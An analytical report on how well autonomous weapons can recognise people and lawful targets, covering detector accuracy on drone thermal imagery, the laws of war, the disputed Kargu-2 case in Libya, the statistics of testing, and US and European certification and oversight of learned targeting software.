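Template matching is hard to apply to people because their bodies bend into so many shapes. A library that allowed only four positions for each of ten joints would need 4¹⁰, or about a million, poses. Storing each pose from 72 directions would take about 75 million templates, without allowing for coats, rucksacks or a wall that hides the legs. A library of that size would also match fence posts and bushes by accident, and a threshold high enough to exclude them would exclude many people too. Heat is also an unreliable cue, because a thick coat hides much of the body's warmth, the ground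 on a hot afternoon can be as warm as skin, and animals such as sheep are warm too.

A learned detector doesn't need a separate template for every pose, because training on thousands of pictures can teach it what the poses have in common. Template matching could already recognize tanks, but stored signatures could hardly handle people, so people are the clearest case in which learning widens the range of targets.

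A person's appearance may still not show whose side they are on, since some fighters wear jeans and some hunters wear camouflage. At 100 metres, a camera that spreads 640 pixels over 40 degrees covers about 11 centimetres per pixel, so a standing person appears about 16 pixels tall and 5 wide. A 90-centimetre rifle is 8 pixels long and less than a pixel wide, as is the handle of a garden tool.

### Weapons that react to a person without recognising one

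Armies have long used weapons that are set off by their victims. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), classifies mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. A sensor reading, such as weight, heat or movement, triggers the mine, and the person who laid it doesn't know who will set it off or when.

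Some sentry guns also detect people by heat or movement. South Korea developed one, the SGR-A1, for its border with North Korea. Officials have said that a soldier approves each shot, though accounts differ on whether the gun also has an automatic mode. Fences and warning signs make such a gun less dangerous to civilians by keeping most of them out. Forgotten minefields lack these protections, and farmers return to them after the war. In 1997 many states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

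A learned detector would recognise a person far better than a pressure plate does. This would not by itself protect civilians, because a mine that exploded only for people would kill fewer animals but just as many civilians, including children.

### How well detectors find small people

Much of the research uses HIT-UAV, a public dataset of thermal images taken by drones at heights of 60 to 130 metres. People in such images fill a few tens of pixels or fewer. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) cites a survey that identifies this lack of pixels as the main obstacle to accuracy.

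Small targets also make detection scores hard to interpret. Evaluators usually count a detection as correct if the detector's box overlaps the true box enough, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If a 60-by-60-pixel box is 2 pixels off to one side, the overlap is 94%. The same error with a 6-by-6 box gives 50%, which many tests use as the threshold for a correct detection. A detector can therefore score poorly even if it found nearly everyone, and results under different overlap rules are not comparable.

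Faults in the test data can make a detector look better than it is. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) examined how HIT-UAV divides its 2,898 pictures, which contain 12,312 labelled people. It inferred from the file numbers that the pictures came from 39 recording sessions, all of which had pictures in both the training and the test set. A detector could therefore be tested on the same people and ground it had seen in training. The paper held out whole sessions instead, but cautioned that its sessions had not been checked against flight logs.

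The team examined a release of HERIDAL, an image set for mountain rescue, in which 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. If each image showed the same number of people, a detector that found everyone in the copies but only half the people in the other 37 images would score 82%, although it found only 50% of the people in new images.

The same team also ran field trials with one person at distances of about 9 to 117 metres. On one of the days, the person stood still in four poses, with and without a bright vest. Such trials can show the effect of distance, posture and clothing, but all 276 samples from that day are of the same person, so they provide little evidence of how results vary between people.

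Posture can strongly affect detection. In simulated search-and-rescue scenes without any typical human shape, the best ordinary detector in *HitoMi-Cam* (2025), the YOLOv5l network, had an average precision of 53.8%. A method that recognised clothing by how fabric reflects different wavelengths reached 93.5%. The networks had learned from everyday photographs, in which few people lie crumpled on the ground, and training on such postures might have narrowed the gap. The comparison also used a lenient overlap threshold of 20%. Still, the result suggests that detectors may also miss wounded people, whose posture may be just as unusual. A weapon that misses them spares them by accident, and improving its detection of people lying down would remove that protection unless it could also recognise that they are hurt.

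The labels in these data sets are another limit. RGBTDronePerson, one of the sets that *MQCODet* (2026) uses, has 6,125 pairs of visible and thermal images with the labels "person", "rider", "crowd" and "uncertain". Researchers usually leave the uncertain cases out of both training and scoring. VTUAV-det has 16,770 pairs and only the label "person". A network trained on either set has not been taught to tell a soldier from a civilian, and it has not been scored on figures that the labellers could not make out.

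According to *Correctness Metric Matters*, recent work on HIT-UAV has improved the detection of tiny people without checking whether the detectors' confidence scores are reliable. The paper's researchers had earlier found that poor calibration arises in training and that rescaling the scores afterwards cannot correct it. If that holds generally, temperature scaling would not be enough to calibrate these detectors, and a rule such as "attack above 90%" would have no known error rate.

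Engineers in Ukraine report the same difficulties in practice. One, whom Velhan calls Tony, said that reliable AI guidance was "extremely difficult" to achieve, especially when it must confidently recognize troops on foot without advanced optics. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, known as Jack, told Euromaidan Press (*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*) that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels wide, and that good thermal cameras are expensive. An officer in the Unmanned Systems Forces said that models trained on plenty of footage of Russian tanks still missed many things that pilots could see. If such models miss tanks, they will miss people on foot more often.

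These impressions aren't backed by counts, but they come from people who build or use the technology and have no obvious reason to understate its performance. Merlin Hipp of Lancelot Systems, a German company that sells the technology, took the opposite view. He said the company's model identified Russian targets with more than 80% certainty and might soon match the best pilots. His demonstration used pictures of combat vehicles, and the percentages were the model's confidence scores, which don't show how often it was right.

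### From a person to a lawful target

Detecting people, even perfectly, is only the easiest part of deciding whether the laws of war permit an attack. Attackers may not target civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting, or soldiers who have surrendered or are out of action through wounds or sickness. Under the main treaty on the subject, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

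| Question about the person | What a camera may show | What it may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a person? | Shape, heat, movement | Someone behind branches or in an unusual posture |
| Is the person armed? | A long object in the hands | Whether it is a rifle or a tool |
| Is the person wounded? | Someone lying still | Whether he is hurt, asleep or taking aim |
| Is the person surrendering? | Raised hands, a white flag | What the gesture means |
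| Is the person a civilian? | Clothing, companions, surroundings | Why the person is there |

The ICRC gives an example for the last row. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for his own profit keeps his protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it while he is doing so. The two may look exactly alike. A white flag is also ambiguous, since Belgium and France regard it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. A soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may also look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder his.

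Because a person's status can change within seconds and a tank's does not, the ICRC regards the designs of weapons, warships and military radars as a far safer basis for a target profile. It would be less confident about trucks that soldiers have taken over, because civilians fleeing the fighting may drive similar ones. A profile for a troop carrier can cause the same problem where civilian vehicles might match it. Learned vehicle recognisers lost most of their accuracy when the ground changed, so a user would find it especially hard to predict what a weapon that uses one would accept as a target in an unfamiliar town.

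### Twenty fighters among a thousand people

When targets are rare, most of a weapon's detections can be wrong, as in the example of the road with 5 tanks and 500 buses. In a hypothetical town district, 1,000 people are in the open and 20 of them are fighters. If a weapon's software flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it flags 18 fighters and 49 other people. If the weapon attacked all 67, about 73% of its attacks would be on the wrong person.

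With π as the fighters' share of the crowd, d as the detection rate and f as the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged people who are fighters is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Improving d hardly helps. If the software flagged all 20 fighters, the share would rise only to 29%. Reducing f helps much more.

| False-alarm rate | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of fighters among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
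| 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 1% | 18 | about 10 | 65% |
| 0.2% | 18 | about 2 | 90% |

The result also improves where there are few civilians. But the 5% false-alarm rate was the error rate for civilians, and software that goes by uniforms will flag a wounded soldier about as often as any other. In a trench with 95 able-bodied soldiers and 5 wounded ones, it would flag about 86 of the able-bodied and 4 or 5 of the wounded. One attack in twenty would then hit a protected person, however good the software was at recognising uniforms. Using the 5% rate for the wounded in the formula would make it seem that nearly every attack was lawful.

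A second look doesn't help if a farmer carrying a pipe looks like a man with a launcher in every picture. Handing the 67 cases to an operator helps mainly if the operator has information the software lacks, such as a report of where civilians are sheltering.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a drone has hunted people by itself comes from Libya. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that when Turkish-backed government forces drove back Khalifa Haftar's forces in 2020, unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition from the Turkish state-owned company STM. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

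The Independent reported this passage under the headline *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed*, which goes further than the wording supports. The word "or" leaves open which kind of drone struck whom, and a convoy consists of vehicles, which a drone could attack without recognising a person. "Programmed to" describes what the weapon could do, not whether anyone used it that way in a particular attack. The panel named no date, place or victim. Its next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but the phrase seems to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence vehicles. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), an analysis from the US military academy at West Point, also notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

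The panel presented little evidence on this point. In its list of embargo violations, it dated the identification of the Kargu-2 to 27 May 2020, two months after the government's offensive began. Its annex on the drone is a one-page infographic. It cited confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, published analyses and social media for its account of the campaign.

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously and said that an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. Demir, a Turkish official quoted in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, said that the Turkish armed forces had an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order. Neither statement records what a particular drone did in Libya, where Turkish advisers were working with local forces.

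STM's marketing described the Kargu differently. The Independent reported that, according to the company, the drone used machine learning to classify objects so that it could "select and engage" targets. Both descriptions could be true if the software proposed targets and an operator approved them. STM later announced that each drone in a swarm could make its own decisions without a central command unit, but this doesn't establish how the Kargu worked in 2020.

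Witnesses could not have settled the matter either. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that an autonomous drone looks just like any other from the ground. Investigators would need either a recovered drone with readable software, like the ones from Zaporizhzhia, or its flight records. The software would show whether "person" was among the target types it accepted, and the records would show whether anyone had approved the attack. The Kargu-2 case is evidence that a maker advertised such a function and that UN experts believed someone had used it, but it provides no measurement of how well a weapon can recognise people.

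### The proposed ban and the case for better recognition

The ICRC's 2026 paper *Autonomous weapons* proposes a ban on targeting people that covers force "against persons directly as opposed to against objects", so the ban would not cover a missile that finds a tank with its crew inside. The paper would allow such a weapon only against objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present. It doesn't count locking on to a target that somebody has already chosen as autonomy, so the proposal wouldn't apply to a drone that follows a soldier its pilot has marked.

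One legal argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people is that a user can hardly judge every possible strike in advance if the weapon may encounter anyone. The ICRC adds that using many weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury could amount to fighting without leaving survivors, which the law forbids. It also thinks a ban is easier to achieve now, because most existing autonomous weapons attack missiles, radars and warships. A ban may already be getting harder to achieve, given unconfirmed reports that Ukrainian quadcopters have killed soldiers in autonomous mode.

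The ICRC cited ethical considerations as well as the law in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons (ICRC 2022). Kayser and Pletsch argue that killing people because they match a simplified profile violates their dignity, and fear that biased recognition software would do the most harm to already marginalised groups. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution in favour of negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Anews, though this was not a vote on the specific ban the ICRC proposed.

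The main counter-argument is that better recognition could save civilian lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine doesn't panic, seek revenge or shoot first to protect itself, so it might one day respect the laws of war better than soldiers do. The legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu, whom the ICRC quotes, objects to weapons "without appropriate capabilities to identify and spare victims of war". His objection would not apply to a weapon that had those capabilities.

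Recognition can also be used to call off attacks, for example by having a missile aimed at a tank abort whenever its software detects a person on foot nearby. The software doesn't have to judge who the person is, and a false alarm wastes a missile instead of killing someone. A detector that finds 90% of people would still miss a lone bystander one time in ten, and would always miss people under a roof. But the missile would be no more dangerous to bystanders than one without the detector, provided commanders didn't treat the detector as a reason to fire into busier streets. A ban on targeting people would not rule out this use.

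For weapons that do target people, the claim about sparing civilians compares software with human pilots, and nobody has published the figures for either. Researchers would have to show the same recorded encounters to the software and to experienced drone pilots, then count how many protected people each would have attacked. The recordings would need to include farmers, medics, wounded soldiers and people surrendering, in places that were not in the training data. Testers would need about 1,500 independent encounters with protected people, without a single mistake, to show with 95% confidence that a weapon wrongly attacks fewer than 0.2% of them, the rate in the last row of the table.

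Such a test would have to leave out cases where nobody could supply the right answer. The recording of the weapons thief, for example, doesn't show his motive, so the pilot and the software could classify him correctly only by luck. A good result would therefore be most convincing for places where such cases are rare, such as a front line that civilians have left, and least convincing for a town.

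Such evidence could change the mind of a government that opposes these weapons because it expects them to kill more civilians. But Kayser and Pletsch's objection about dignity would remain even if the software made fewer mistakes than the pilots.

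## What testing and certification can show

Armed forces rarely wait for a study of 1,500 encounters before buying a weapon. They rely on their own tests, and most of their testing procedures are designed for weapons that follow rules written by engineers.

### Qualifying a seeker with written rules

Qualification starts with written requirements, for example that a seeker must reject any vehicle narrower than 3 metres. Engineers link each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out and to the tests that check that code. An auditor can follow these links in both directions to find requirements that were never implemented, as well as code that no requirement covers and that may do something nobody asked for.

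Testers then run trials that come progressively closer to combat. In a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, they mount the real seeker on a table that tilts and turns like a missile in flight, show it an artificial scene, and use a computer to calculate the flight path from the seeker's steering commands. They can repeat an approach hundreds of times, changing one detail each time, but the test covers only scenes that the scene generator can produce. In captive-carry flights, an aircraft carries the seeker over real ground without releasing the weapon, and engineers can replay the recordings through later versions of the software. The aircraft doesn't dive into the target, though, so the recordings lack the last seconds of an attack.

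Live firings test everything together, but each one destroys a weapon. The Pentagon's test director approves how many test articles a programme may buy for its live-fire tests, according to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university. Safety boards then look for hazards such as a warhead that arms too early.

Lawyers also review the weapon. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the Department of Defense buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. To judge whether a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians, the lawyers need testers to measure how often it confuses them.

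Schachter observes that designers usually test their own methods in published papers, but that independent evaluation, blind tests, field tests and regression tests (repeating old tests after a software change) determine whether a system is fit for use.

### Faults that got through

Readable code can still contain fatal mistakes. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Congressional investigators reported in 1992 that the system's clock caused the failure. It counted in tenths of a second, which have no exact binary form, so each tick added an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of continuous running, or 3.6 million ticks, the error was 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the system searched the wrong part of the sky.

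The designers expected crews to run Patriot for only a few hours at a time, and the tests reflected that. Investigators could trace the fault to a specific calculation, which programmers could then correct for every battery. Tests can also reveal a fault that the army does too little about, as with the misclassifications that testers saw before Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

### Where a learned classifier breaks the chain

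*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the SAE International and EUROCAE committee drafting a civil aviation standard for learned software, described a traceability problem to US regulators. In conventional engineering, people write the design for others to read and can trace the source code to the functions it serves. In machine learning, the computer produces the detailed design, which nobody can trace directly to those functions. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) likewise describes functions "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements".

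Engineers can trace the program that runs a neural network, but this proves little about how the network will respond to a given image. Certifiers of ordinary software check that the tests have run every line of code, and in a rule-based seeker this shows whether the tests have tried every rule. A network's program consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and almost any image runs all of them. A test with one photograph of a tank could therefore run nearly all the code without showing how the network responds to a bus.

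Whether the network rejects buses depends mainly on its training pictures, so the pictures become part of the specification. If every bus in them is yellow, the developers have in effect specified only yellow buses, whatever the contract requires. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, therefore sets rules for the data as well as the software. Developers use one set of examples for training and another for tuning, and share a third with the testers. Testers keep an independent set that developers never see, which shares no examples with the others and includes conditions absent from training.

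The manual also requires testers to account for the different models that repeated training on the same data can produce. The differences can be very large, as they were among Rainey and colleagues' 50 networks at a steep viewing angle. Testers can therefore approve a particular set of weights, but not the training procedure that produced it. Even those weights may change if engineers compress the network to fit a small processor, so the manual has testers consider the effects of compression too.

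Retraining a network to recognise an eleventh vehicle can change every weight, so the network needs testing again. If the old and new versions each misidentify 5% of test pictures, they may fail on the same pictures or on completely different ones. If they are completely different, all the new version's errors are on pictures the old one got right. Adding an eleventh vehicle to a template library leaves the scores for the other ten unchanged. A picture's label changes only if the new template scores highest, and engineers can find every such case in their old recordings.

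### Thousands of trials without a failure

Testers who can't derive a failure rate from the design have to measure it. If a seeker fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the number of trials needed to rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

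| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure, one condition | Trials for ten conditions tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 30,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 300,000 |

The ten conditions might include forest, desert, snow and towns. If testers spread 3,000 trials evenly over them, they can still bound the average failure rate at 0.1%, provided that the weapon will meet the conditions equally often. The 300 trials in each condition give a bound of only 1% for that condition, which is the bound that applies if a commander sends every missile to towns.

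These are minimums, because a good seeker can fail the test by bad luck. A seeker with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Even one with a true rate of 0.01% has only a 5% chance of completing all 30,000 without a failure, since it would fail three times on average. If testers allow one failure, they need about 4,700 trials to rule out a 0.1% failure rate in one condition, and if they allow two, they need about 6,300.

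The trials must also be independent, which frames from one flight are not. Suppose an aircraft makes 10 flights and records 300 frames on each. If the outcomes of two frames from the same flight have a correlation of ρ, the frames are worth roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent trials, where n is the total number of frames and m is the number per flight. With a ρ of 0.5, the 3,000 frames are worth about 20 trials. Twenty trials without a failure leave a failure rate of up to 14% possible.

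Repeated retraining and testing can also let a network pass by chance. A network with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing a 3,000-trial test without a failure. If its maker tests 20 retrained versions with that same failure rate, and they fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Keeping the test pictures secret doesn't prevent this if the maker can submit unlimited versions.

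### Where physics can replace trials

This arithmetic doesn't depend on how the seeker works, so a template matcher needs just as many trials if testers only count passes and failures. Older methods have an advantage because engineers can often predict their scores between the tested points and measure how far those scores are from the threshold.

Suppose a physical model of a tank predicts that the match score r never falls below 0.8 between two stored views, and the threshold is 0.6. Captive-carry flights show that measured scores vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.05. The threshold is four standard deviations below the lowest predicted score, so if the variation follows a normal distribution, the seeker misses the tank about 3 times in 100,000. Fifty measurements could be enough to estimate the standard deviation reasonably well, whereas counting misses would take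 almost 100,000 trials to support the same claim.

This saving depends on the model being accurate and on the assumption of a normal distribution. A branch across the turret may lower r much more than ordinary variation does. The Tomahawk's forecasting software also underestimated the loss from geometric errors, so flight tests are needed to check the model too. False matches are harder to predict because nobody has a physical model of every object in a street.

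The simplest rules are the easiest to test because they depend most directly on physics. A receiver with a frequency limit, like the one in the Harpy example, will reject a navigation radar as reliably in a forest as in a desert, so engineers can check the filter on a laboratory bench without repeating the test in different landscapes.

Testers can record a neural network's scores, as they can a template matcher's, but they have no comparable model of how the network's scores change between tested points. In Shaya's radar experiments, accuracy dropped steeply over the first 15 degrees away from a training angle, and the size of the drop varied widely. Simulated images can supply 30,000 trials cheaply, but the resulting bound on the error rate is established only for simulated conditions. In Ratches's comparison, false-alarm rates differed greatly between real and computer-generated backgrounds,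 which is a reason not to assume that the bound holds outside the simulator.

### Rules for learned software

The testing clauses of Directive 3000.09 apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so a homing missile that needs no senior review must still meet them. They require realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, including a search for unexpected behaviour. Any software change after the initial operational tests requires further testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. The weapon's owner must also monitor whether changes in its surroundings call for new tests.

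Another clause requires tests to confirm that the algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". So the directive calls for quick updates and a new check after each one, which is difficult if a check takes thousands of trials. It doesn't specify how many trials are enough or what failure rate is acceptable. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Whether retraining on new images counts as a substantial change is a matter of judgement.

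A 2025 Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems recommends adversarial testing, continuous testing and runtime assurance. In runtime assurance, a simpler program monitors the learned one and overrides it when it exceeds set limits. For example, a seeker could ignore any "tank" outside the search box or longer than 12 metres, and engineers could certify this rule by traditional methods.

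If the network mistakes 1% of buses for tanks, the length rule lets 10% of buses through, and the two errors are unrelated, the combined error rate is 0.1%. Testers could then bound the two rates separately with about 300 and 30 trials, at slightly lower overall confidence, instead of using 3,000 trials to bound the combined rate directly. But the errors may well be related, since a short bus is more likely to pass the length rule and is also closer to a tank in size, which may make the network more likely to mistake it for one.

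Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers a system's whole life, from requirements and data to use, and makes named senior officers responsible for the risks. It sets out duties and procedures but no general failure rate. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems, and recommended that one senior leader take charge of developing one.

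Civil aviation regulators have no authority over weapons, but they have worked longest on certifying software that could kill people. They grade equipment from level A, where failure could destroy an aircraft, to level E, where failure doesn't affect safety. The first edition of the SAE and EUROCAE standard for learned software would allow it only up to level C, where failure may injure people but shouldn't kill them, and would require the network to stop learning once in use. Software that chooses what a missile hits would fall outside the standard because its errors could kill people.

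In August 2025 the committee was still dealing with about 1,800 comments on its draft and hoped to publish it in June 2026. An undated EUROCAE page gives the target as the end of December 2026. It is unclear whether a final version exists.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a similar approach called learning assurance. Applicants have to define the conditions in which their software will operate and show that their data cover those conditions. The agency's 2024 guidance covers software that assists or works with a person, so a seeker that picks a target without supervision would not fit it. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first detailed rules.

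### Fewer testers and shorter reviews

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent testing authority, issued the department's manual on testing AI. A few months later, in May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the number had risen to 45 by September 2025. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, though some of the programmes removed had finished testing or been cancelled.

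The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and its attached briefing that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight. Cancelling a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. The remaining staff reported gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, which matters for seekers that an enemy will try to jam or deceive. GAO described a risk that weapons reach troops with undocumented faults, but reported no confirmed case.

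Outsiders can also see less of the test results. On 30 July 2026 the office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public access, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to compile the details into profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, since a published list of a seeker's failures would help an enemy, but the reports were also one of the few ways for the public to compare a manufacturer's claims with independent tests.

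A memorandum of 28 September 2026 shortened some approvals, for counter-drone weapons only. According to ExecutiveGov, legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need, and a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers are to give interim permission when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Ten days may be enough to review a gun with a new mount, but the effect on a retrained classifier depends largely on whether officials treat new weights as a material change.

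Monitoring after deployment is uncertain too. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a GAO survey of officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

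Congress included a section on notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09 in the defence act for fiscal 2026 (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). A Senate panel has also approved a proposal to write the directive's review process and testing criteria into law. The proposal would require weapons to keep records of their target selection data and logic (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). For a learned classifier, such a record could contain the image and the classifier's scores, but no rule that explains the scores.

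### The front line as a test range

Soldiers in Ukraine try new modules against real vehicles and jamming, and developers can update the software when the enemy changes its paint or radio frequencies. Supporters of this approach can argue that it tests a weapon better than any test range. A certificate also goes out of date, since a network that passes after a year of tests may face trucks painted in patterns that were not in use when the tests began.

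Hegseth created Project Agincourt in September 2026 to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous systems. Its leaders wrote in an October letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems to expand. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the letter gives no date for the start of operational testing.

Combat is a good test of things that happen often. If one module hits 20 times in 100 launches and another 50 times under similar conditions, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Small trials can't establish even that. In the Ukrainian ministry's test of seven companies, three hits out of three would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

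Rare errors are much harder to measure in combat. Suppose soldiers launch 3,000 drones with the same software and find out what 300 of them hit. If none of the 300 attacked the wrong object, the error rate could still be 1%. The known outcomes are also not a random sample, because the video often disappears when the radio link fails, which is when the software steers by itself. If developers update the software every month, the count restarts with each update.

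Most hits in combat come from drones whose pilots chose the target, so they don't show whether a classifier would have told a tank from a bus. Few civilians are at the front line, so results there are a poor guide to how a weapon would perform in a town. A weapon that attacks the wrong object once in 1,000 launches will do so about three times in 3,000, so measuring its error rate in combat harms people who never agreed to take part in a test.

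Developers can avoid some of this harm by running a new classifier in the background, with no control over the attack, while a pilot chooses the target. The drone stores the video, the classifier's labels and the pilot's choice. Recovered drones and reconnaissance flights could provide thousands of comparisons, including scenes in which the pilot decided not to attack. The pilot's choice isn't always correct, so other people would have to check the cases where the pilot and the classifier disagree and a sample of those where they agree.
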